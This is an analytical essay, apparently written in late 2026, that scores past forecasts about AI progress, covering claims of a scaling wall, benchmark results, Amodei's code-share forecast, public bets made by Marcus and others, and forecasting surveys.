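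Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to the reports on X that "there is no wall". This was no better as a forecast than the claims it denied. He may have meant that OpenAI's models would keep improving by some method, and o3 supported that five weeks later. He may instead have meant that pretraining was as productive as ever, but he offered no evidence for that and had an obvious commercial reason to say it.

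### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Altman called it a giant, expensive model and warned that it wouldn't "crush benchmarks". GPT-4.5 was the closest the public had to a test of the November reports, because it came from a very large pretraining run without the reasoning training OpenAI had given o1.

OpenAI's own figures compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

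| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5's 18-point gain on science questions is too large to call a plateau, although some of it may have come from better data and later training rather than scale. But o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 on all three benchmarks at a small fraction of the price. OpenAI charged 30 times as much for input text with GPT-4.5 as with GPT-4o, and within two months it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API. Pretraining was still bringing gains, but they had become poor value compared with those from reasoning. This fits the view that pretraining was on hold because something cheaper had come along.

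Marcus called GPT-4.5 a "nothing burger" and GPT-5 "still fantasy". He gave no measure for the first remark. The second was closer to a forecast, but a model's name is a poor threshold because a company can call any model GPT-5 at any time.

OpenAI did so on 7 August 2025, after Altman had spent months raising expectations and had compared the model to an expert with a PhD. The software that chose between the fast and the slower version of GPT-5 failed on the first day, so many people got worse answers than they should have. Marcus summed it up in the title of an essay, *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*. In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*

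Much of the disappointment depended on what people compared GPT-5 with. It scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, while o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier, scored 69.1%. GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had been using, scored about 31%. The gain was therefore about six points over o3 and about 44 over GPT-4o. OpenAI had taken nearly three years to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but by 2025 it was releasing improvements every few months, so each one looked small compared with the last.

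GPT-5 was also a bad test of whether larger pretraining runs still produced better models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025) that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. If that is right, people who cited GPT-5 as proof that scaling had failed were citing a model whose training compute OpenAI had not scaled up.

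Newport's question can't be scored as right or wrong because it made no explicit claim and gave no measure or date. If it implied that models would stay close to GPT-5's level, that implication was wrong, since models moved well past that level over the following year.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index can test

In most of these disputes, people compared models on whichever benchmark was in the news. The Epoch Capabilities Index was designed to avoid this by combining dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch and researchers at Google DeepMind described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method borrows from statistics used in school testing to compare pupils who took different exams.

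The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the published scores at once. No model has a score on every benchmark, but enough models share benchmarks to put a 2023 model and a 2026 model on the same scale. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

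The formula also shows why people so often see plateaus on single benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and the best model scores 50% on it. If capability then rises by 14 points a year, the score will be 80% after one year, 94% after two and 98% after three. The annual gains shrink from 30 percentage points to 14 and then to four, although the models are improving at the same rate throughout.

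To look for a change of pace, Epoch takes the models that set a new record when they were released and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, choosing the date that gives the best fit. In December 2025 it reported a break in April 2024, with growth of about eight points a year before it and 15 after. Adding a breakpoint never makes the fit worse, so finding one doesn't prove that the pace changed, but a near doubling of the rate is hard to attribute to noise. The date is less certain. In a September 2026 update, Epoch put growth at about 14 points a year since September 2024.

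OpenAI released its preview of o1 in September 2024, so the press reports of a slowdown appeared about two months into a period of unusually fast growth.

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* gives the previous record as 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. A week later, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Claude. A trend of 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 gives about 168 for November 2026, so the best models were about six points ahead of it.

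These results refute the claim that AI models in general stopped improving, or slowed sharply, in late 2024 or after GPT-5. A sceptic who believed this in November 2024 should have expected growth well below the earlier rate of eight points a year, but growth was much higher.

The index results don't refute Sutskever. The index scores complete systems, and a developer can raise a system's score with a larger pretraining run, better data, more reinforcement learning or more time to reason. The line could look the same even if reasoning had produced all the gains since 2024. The break in the line also coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which gives his view some support. Testing models on ARC-AGI with their reasoning turned off is a rough way to separate the effects of pretraining and reasoning. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the latest models still did poorly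 on ARC-AGI-1 in this condition. However, ARC-AGI-1 tests one narrow kind of task, and GPT-4.5's gains in science and mathematics suggest that pretraining still helped.

The index also doesn't show what the gains cost. It plots capability against time, and the leading companies have increased their spending enormously over the same period, so each added point could be getting more expensive while the line stays straight. Because the index is built from benchmarks, training aimed at benchmarks can raise it without making models equally more useful at work.

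Sceptics could easily make their next claim scorable. Someone who thinks progress is about to halve could state a probability that no model will score above 181 by 9 November 2027. That limit allows seven points of growth instead of 14.

### The AI100 panel on the limits of scaling

The most authoritative recent statement about limits is from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The third panel, with 12 members led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, published its report on 10 November 2026, the day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

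*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's main conclusions. In the first, the panel attributes the main advances in generative AI since 2021 to scaling, and adds that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", which are moving the frontier towards reasoning and test-time compute. In the last, the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and warns that the next five should be just as surprising if that pace continues.

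Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, gives two reasons: new, high-quality data is becoming scarce, and the computing for the largest models costs too much. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to drive the next phase. The headline is stronger than the panel's words, because a constraint can make scaling slower or more expensive without ending it. A reader who saw only the headline would not guess that the same report expects five more years of surprises.

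The panel was therefore making the same kind of claim as Sutskever, that growth in pretraining is meeting limits while other methods take over. The Epoch index can't contradict this, because it measures what models can do rather than what goes into them. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* summarises another Stanford publication, the 2026 AI Index, as finding that capability is "accelerating, not plateauing". That finding doesn't contradict the panel's claim either, because it is also about what models can do.

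The panel's claim can't be scored as worded. The panel set no threshold for "running into" constraints, and the claim about them was arguably already true in 2022, when chips were scarce and expensive. Part of the sentence describes a shift that had been under way for two years. Predicting smaller models was riskier, but outsiders couldn't check that prediction because the leading companies rarely publish the size of their models.

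The claim about data comes closest to having a date. According to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, Stanford's AI Index has cited projections that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality human text between 2026 and 2032. A forecast based on these projections would have to define that supply, including whether AI-written text counts. It would also have to specify a consequence, because a company could run out of new human text and still improve its models by other means.

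The claim about computing is easier to make testable. The panel could have given a probability that, by the end of 2028, no developer will have pretrained a model with more than ten times the computing of the largest run known in November 2026, according to Epoch's estimates. If constraints on computing are limiting developers, that probability should be high. AI100 is unusually well placed to check its own forecasts, since every panel answers the same 12 standing questions and compares its answers with the previous panel's. The next report is due in 2031.

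## Predictions that AI was about to prove itself, and the bets made against them

People who expected AI to succeed soon have often been as vague as those who expected it to stall. Several sceptics responded by writing their own tests and offering to bet on the results.

### Musk's forecast for 2029

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. He didn't say what an AGI would have to do. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, proposed a definition: flexible and general intelligence, at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's. Because nobody could judge that directly, he added five tasks that he expected AI to fail in 2029:

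- watch a film and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives
- read a novel and reliably answer the same kinds of question, going beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, or by talking to a non-expert, without gluing existing libraries together
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

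Musk would win if AI managed three of the five. Marcus staked $100,000. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched him, and other backers brought the total to $500,000 within days, according to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). Musk didn't reply to the offer. Wadhwa called it an even-money bet in an article for Duke CE, a business-education company. On those terms, Musk would break even on average if his chance of winning were 50%, and someone who thinks AGI "most likely" by 2029 should put the chance higher.

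The offer was more precise than the forecast, but it set no pass mark for the film or the novel and named no judge. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three tasks, since three separate systems would not count as general. The condition is sensible, and adding it late did no harm because nobody had accepted the offer, but it makes Musk's side of the bet harder to win.

Even so, Musk might well have won. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows forecasts on related questions, including a 96% chance that AI will complete more than two of Marcus's tasks before 2030. The forecasters gave the novel task a 99% chance and the proofs task a 90% chance.

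### Musk's guess for the end of 2025

In April 2024 Musk made a much bolder forecast, guessing that there would be AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". The headline of one news report, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024), made the claim firmer by leaving out the "probably" and the fact that he was guessing.

Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Marcus told Musk about the offer in an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk didn't answer this offer either, and his staff didn't respond when the Wall Street Journal asked about the bet.

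A few days later, Marcus admitted that he wouldn't have taken the bet in Musk's place. He understood Musk to mean that AI would do any intellectual work that any human can do, in which case a single counterexample would be enough for Marcus and Hankejh to win. Marcus listed 14 things he doubted AI could do by the deadline. About half were physical, such as riding a mountain bike through a forest, even though he had understood the claim to be about intellectual work.

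On Marcus's reading, the forecast failed. In late 2025, even with added software, Gemini 3 Pro scored below the average person on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Musk had moved his date by then. Mind Matters quotes him as saying, some months after the first guess, that AI would be able to do anything a human can do "possibly within the next year or two", which no outcome could contradict because of the word "possibly". He also said that AI was getting ten times better each year, without naming a measure. In the same article, Mind Matters questions whether OpenAI's o1 was really 100 times better than GPT-4, as two years at that rate would imply.

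### What an untaken bet shows

Wadhwa and Marcus argued in 2022 that Musk should take the bet if he believed his forecast, and otherwise admit it was an off-the-cuff hunch. This doesn't follow, because Musk could have believed his forecast and still not taken the bet. They also called half a million dollars "chump change" for him, and if the sum was too small to tempt him, his not taking the bet doesn't show what he believed. He may have disliked terms that an opponent had written, not wanted to give the opponent publicity, or not cared.

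He ignored both the 2022 offer, which looks favourable to him, and the 2024 offer, which he would almost certainly have lost. This also fits badly with the idea that people ignore bets they expect to lose.

An untaken offer isn't strong evidence about the person making it either. One of Marcus's readers set up a prediction market on whether Musk would accept the 2024 bet, and 93% of participants, including Marcus, thought he wouldn't. If the chance of acceptance is 7%, someone who offers a $1 million bet they are certain to lose will lose $70,000 on average. Marcus was probably sincere, since he had good reason to think he would win, but he was risking much less than the size of the offer suggests.

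The offers produced written tasks that forecasters could assign probabilities to. Marcus later reused most of these tasks in a bet that someone accepted.

### Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code

In a talk on 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI was writing "essentially all of the code". He said people would still have to decide what a program should do, how to design it and whether the design was secure.

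The forecast had a threshold and a deadline no later than 10 September 2025, but Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. He was answering a question about jobs across the economy, which suggests he meant all software. But he introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all code produced by anyone. It also wrote in a photo caption that AI would be writing all code within a year, dropping his "may".

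Nobody had a reliable figure for all software when the deadline came. In September 2025 The Information's column *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out* asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, about the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20–25% of the code that went into finished products. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but both figures are so far below the predicted 90% that the forecast very probably failed if it meant all software.

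The narrow reading, which treats the forecast as a claim about Anthropic alone, is easier to check. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published in October 2025 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, judged the forecast on this reading and called it the charitable interpretation. It estimated from Amodei's remarks and private conversations with staff that AI wrote about half the lines merged into Anthropic's shared code. The share was around 90% on a minority of teams. Counting every useful script, including those run once and thrown away, might also have brought the company's total close to 90%.

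A commenter on *Dario Amodei*, a forum post about the forecast, doubted that the narrow reading was the charitable one, because companies that write a lot of routine code might use AI more than a company building something new. But Anthropic's staff had easy access to Claude and a strong reason to use it, so the company is still a sensible place to look for a high figure.

Amodei's own account was confusing. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, put the company's figure at "pretty much 100%".

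Anthropic's official figures were lower and came later. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May. Anthropic reported more than 90% for September in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, according to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026).

| Date | Who gave the figure | What it covers | AI's share |
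|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Merged code at Anthropic | Low single digits |
| September 2025 | Claude, asked by The Information | Code in finished products, all companies | 20–25% |
| September 2025 | Amodei | Code written at Anthropic | "70, 80, 90%" |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | Merged lines at Anthropic | About 50% |
| January 2026 | Cherny | Code at Anthropic | "Pretty much 100%" |
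| May 2026 | Anthropic | Merged code at Anthropic | Over 80% |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's filing | "Contributions" to Anthropic's code | Over 90% |

Amodei therefore missed his deadline on either reading. On the narrow one, the milestone probably came eight to twelve months late, if Anthropic passed 90% between May and September 2026. Redwood Research had expected it to take 9 to 15 months from the forecast, or until June 2026 at the latest, so its estimate may have been slightly early too. Redwood took Amodei to mean that AI had about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. A 65% forecast that fails has a Brier score of 0.42.

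Amodei's prediction missed its deadline but was right about the direction. Claude went from writing almost none of the company's code to writing most of it in little more than a year. A sceptic who treated the missed deadline as evidence of a stall would have made a much larger mistake than Amodei did.

### Why a share of code is a poor measure

AI's share of new code can rise to 90% without programmers writing any less than before, as long as AI adds nine lines for each of theirs. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) made a version of this point a year after Amodei's forecast. The blogger had saved the forecast expecting to laugh at it. He now thought, without offering data for the figure, that AI might well be writing 90% of new code, much of it for programs that nobody would otherwise have written.

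Anthropic's figures show how hard such numbers are to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. For the third quarter, the filing gives an average of more than 45 times the 2024 level. Montoro points out that the company doesn't define "contribution" in the filing, so it could mean a line, a change or a set of changes. The company also doesn't report how much of Claude's code is used without human editing.

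The two figures in the filing are hard to reconcile. If output per engineer is 45 times the 2024 level and people write 10% of it, each engineer writes 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024, when people wrote nearly all the code. That seems very unlikely at a company where engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for each engineer to write no more by hand than in 2024. Either the share is far above 90%, or the two figures measure different things.

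AI's role appears smaller by other measures. ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) reported in September that Claude was doing 26% of the tasks needed to develop Anthropic's new models, up from none in February. When Anthropic surveyed 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with its best model as without AI. Anthropic thought this estimate was somewhat high.

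Redwood Research was more concerned about Amodei's response than about the missed forecast. He had an incentive to make progress look fast, and he never clearly withdrew his "absolutely true" claim. Barnett, by contrast, conceded his bet before he had formally lost. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei made a new forecast that AI might be six to twelve months from handling most or all of software engineering. This is a larger claim than writing the code, and its deadline is January 2027.

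Amodei made a better forecast in the same talk in March 2025, but it received much less attention. He expected that within two to four years, models would be as intelligent as Nobel prizewinners in many fields and able to do any job a person can do remotely by computer. He was 70 or 80 percent confident, and accepted that people might laugh at him for the next ten years if he was wrong. The forecast doesn't specify how to test "as intelligent as", but it has a probability and a final date, March 2029. At 75%, his Brier score would be 0.06 if the forecast came true and 0.56 if it didn't.

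### Schmidt and the mathematicians

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon rival the best mathematicians. Marcus called this fantasy. AI's gold-medal scores on that month's International Mathematical Olympiad gave Schmidt some support, but Olympiad problems are for school pupils and have known solutions, whereas research mathematicians work on unsolved problems.

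AI solved several of those in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day it was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI (2026) published both versions in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settles two other central conjectures in the same area.

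The same month, AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which many computer scientists had used to argue that other problems were hard. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic (2026) reported that a Claude model had found the refutation's central algorithm without human input. AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP followed in November, as Aaronson (2026) described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The VP versus VNP problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s.

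If rivalling the best mathematicians means proving important things they had failed to prove, AI did so within about 15 months of Schmidt's forecast. "Fantasy" was a bad description of something so close. Marcus could answer that Lean is symbolic software and that the results support his case for hybrid systems. But that argument is about how AI succeeded, and he had dismissed the forecast that it would succeed at all.

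Schmidt's forecast looks less secure if it covers everything that a leading mathematician does. Mathematicians also choose which questions matter, invent the concepts that later work depends on and explain results to each other. Proving famous conjectures is little evidence that AI can choose questions or invent concepts, because people had already picked out those conjectures as important. People were also still contributing to the mathematics itself. Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler refutations of the exponential time hypothesis within days.

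### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there, most recently as an adviser on preparing for AGI. Two months later he accepted a bet based on Marcus's tasks. Marcus and Brundage published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024.

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. In that case Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If AI can do seven or fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage's break-even probability is therefore

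20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) = 20/22 ≈ 91%

and Marcus's is 9%. The two men warned readers not to conclude from the odds that Marcus lacked confidence. This is right, since he could have been nearly certain of winning.

Each man also promised to donate his stake whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. The 91% still holds if Brundage would have given $20,000 to his own favourite cause anyway, because winning then adds $2,000 to that cause and losing takes $20,000 from it. But if he thinks well of the charity Marcus would choose, he loses less by being wrong and could reasonably have accepted the bet at a lower probability of winning.

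Brundage could be 91% sure of at least eight successes only if he gave each task about an 89% chance, assuming the tasks were independent and equally likely to succeed. At one point, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave him only a 17% chance. At that probability, the bet would cost his preferred causes about $16,000 on average.

The same page gave a 96% probability that AI would complete three of Marcus's five original tasks by 2030. Part of the gap comes from the earlier deadline in Brundage's bet, but the terms also became much harder for AI. The bettors dropped the cooking task because they didn't want the result to depend on robots. They kept the film, novel, code and proof tasks and added six more, including books, screenplays and discoveries good enough for the world's most famous prizes. A system that completed the film, novel and proof tasks would have won the 2022 bet for Musk, but Brundage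 would need five more tasks to win.

### The ten tasks in December 2026

A panel of judges will decide the bet. Marcus and Brundage must agree on its members, and they gave it broad discretion. The judges will consider whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can therefore count even if no company has attempted it. This avoids the problem that the abandoned APPS benchmark caused in Barnett's bet, but the judges must then estimate what a system could have done.

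The terms allow some tailoring to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Nobody appears to have tested current models on these exact terms, so the table below relies on related evidence.

| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and explain the characters | Unclear; probably close |
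| 2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably met |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality, without obvious inventions | Probably met, but quality is partly a matter of taste |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Unclear |
| 5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Probably met by a system that checks its citations |
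| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or with a non-expert user | Not met |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | Turns on taste |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human involvement | Turns on taste |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement | Arguably met in mathematics |
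| 10. Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably met |

Marcus and Brundage thought that ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, that two needed experts, and that four were at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. Judging by the order of the list, the proofs belong to the hardest group and the video games to the easiest, but AI has done better on the proofs than on the games. Claude Fable 5.2 did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but those are small puzzles on a grid. The task covers almost any commercial game, and many of those have three-dimensional worlds and require quick reactions.

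The proofs task also has the clearest pass mark, because the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the original version. After Litt discussed the task with Ernest Davis, who wrote it, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries or on results that need only a little extra reading. The AI has to correctly convert the proofs in all 20 papers, which come from different fields. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers has only a 36% chance of a perfect score, and it needs about 97% per paper for an even chance. The autumn proofs show that AI can convert difficult mathematics into Lean within a day, but human papers skip steps and sometimes contain errors, so they could be harder to convert than a model's own work.

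The code task is probably the least likely of the ten to be met as written, because of the words "reliably" and "bug-free". Anthropic reported that in May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on its staff's most open-ended programming tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude. That was up 50 percentage points in six months, but it is well short of reliable, and the users were experts. Anthropic also found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Anthropic's very good engineers had let those bugs through, so few human programmers would pass this task either.

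Another problem, as a reader of the bet noted, is that 10,000 lines of an operating system are much harder to write than 10,000 lines of an ordinary website, and some programming languages express far more in a line than others. The judges will have to choose a program, and their choice could determine whether an AI passes the task.

Readers raised a similar problem with the briefs. One excellent brief might be a fluke, yet the terms don't specify the number of briefs or an acceptable failure rate. Marcus partly answered an objection about films with deliberately ambiguous endings. He said if he were a judge, he would accept an answer that called the question hard to settle and gave the considerations on each side.

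Books and screenplays can't have the same kind of pass mark. Even prize juries disagree, and a judge who knows that a machine wrote a novel may read it differently. One reader suggested giving judges unfamiliar texts, some by AI and some by prizewinning writers, without telling them which were which. AI would pass if the judges placed its work among the winners. The result would still depend on taste, but not on the judges' prejudice for or against machines. The terms allow the panel to run such a test but don't require it.

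Another reader objected that almost no one can do prize-level work, so an AI could have general intelligence and still fail these tasks. That is a fair criticism of the list as a definition of AGI. But Marcus and Brundage claimed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, which can be true even if seven would also be good evidence.

The discoveries task is the most surprising one in contention. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the terms require only discoveries of Nobel calibre. Working alone, a model found the key step in refuting the exponential time hypothesis. The refutation removed the basis for many results about hard problems, which is a reasonable example of a paradigm shift. A strict judge could object that mathematics isn't a science in the intended sense, or that a person chose the question.

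Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so he would lose if it failed the code task and the judges rejected both its books and its screenplays. He needs AI to pass at least one of those three tasks and nearly all of those whose results are now unclear or arguable. His position looks better than it did when he made the bet, largely because of the mathematics, but the 91% probability that the odds required is hard to justify. If he did believe 91% and loses, his forecast will have a Brier score of 0.83.

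The bet is still open. AI has until 31 December 2027 to meet the terms, and the judges may take months to decide, so the result might not be known until well into 2028.

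## Forecasts with fixed questions since 2025

Since late 2024, several organisations have asked large groups of people the same questions about AI, each with a deadline and a named source for the answer. Unlike people who make vague claims, participants cannot say afterwards that they meant a different kind of progress. Readers can also compare participants who disagree, because they all forecast the same number. The organisers publish the results however they turn out, while a commentator can stop mentioning a failed prediction.

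Panels have weaknesses too. The organisers tend to choose questions about things that are easy to count. Many participants are volunteers with a strong interest in AI. A benchmark can also change between the forecast and the result.

### AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website about trends in AI, asked people to forecast AI scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. It also asked about AI companies' revenue, public concern about AI and OpenAI's official ratings of its models' risks. Epoch AI analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

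The 421 participants came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, most of them for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Such a group seems more likely than most to overestimate AI.

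| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (1 = a human expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
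| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were good. The largest miss was 20 points, on Cybench, compared with 38 points for the 2021 forecasters on MATH. Some participants also gave 80% intervals, ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the result, though fewer than 150 people gave usable intervals on any one question.

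The overall FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck, because earlier and later answers missed in opposite directions. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the record score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median answer from before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median from after it was about 10% too high.

Some participants forecasting Cybench scores didn't extrapolate the existing trend and expected the tasks to stay hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because doing so would bring more scrutiny.

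Even with fixed questions, some results were hard to determine. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch recorded the final score as 66.3% before correcting it to 72.6%. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems.

Revenue was the biggest surprise. Annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was almost double the median forecast. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even from that higher base, the growth of two to three times that many participants expected would have given at most $19.2 billion. Actual growth was about 4.8 times. This is evidence against the idea that AI was improving only on tests, although revenue measures what customers pay for AI, not how much they gain from it.

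Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores no better or worse than those who expected such machines later. A good forecasting record over one year is therefore weak evidence about whose date for general AI is right.

### Superforecasters, AI experts and the public

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters badly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, and AI experts came much closer. The institute later reported that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025, which gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.95 on that question and the experts a slightly better but still poor 0.84.

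The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), puts questions to superforecasters, AI experts and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI timelines, joined it in August 2025 and compared its forecasts with events in October 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was.

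The misses on FrontierMath were large. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecasting a best score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average of every group, but the score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

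The AI Digest participants forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025. Months later, Todd forecast a lower score for a later date, and the additional information he had by then didn't help him. Epoch's own tests of o3 gave 18.7% at best, lower than OpenAI's figure of about 24%, so a forecaster who started from Epoch's number would have had reason to expect a lower score.

Most LEAP forecasts of AI's use in the economy were also too low, but by less. Most participants expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may have been too high.

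According to Todd, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that when they predicted something within six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code fits this, since Anthropic probably reached 90% between 14 and 18 months after he made it.

A review in October of forecasts for December tends to find that people were too pessimistic, because a forecast of 32% is proved too low as soon as the score passes 32%, while a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. This bias can't explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath, and it doesn't affect the questions about 2025, which had already closed. But because of it, the final results for 2026 will probably look more mixed than Todd's review.

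AI researchers had made much worse forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Each of those problems carries a $1 million prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, AI reached the milestone in less than two years, compared with the median forecast of about 30.

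A median date isn't enough to calculate a Brier score, because someone whose median was 2054 might still have given a small chance to 2026. Todd, however, gave a 7% chance that AI would do it by December 2027, which will score 0.86 if the September solution is confirmed. He explains that he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

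### Why Todd's forecasts were too low

Todd attributes his low forecasts to two errors. He expected progress to slow towards its pre-2024 trend, and he read benchmark scores on a linear scale.

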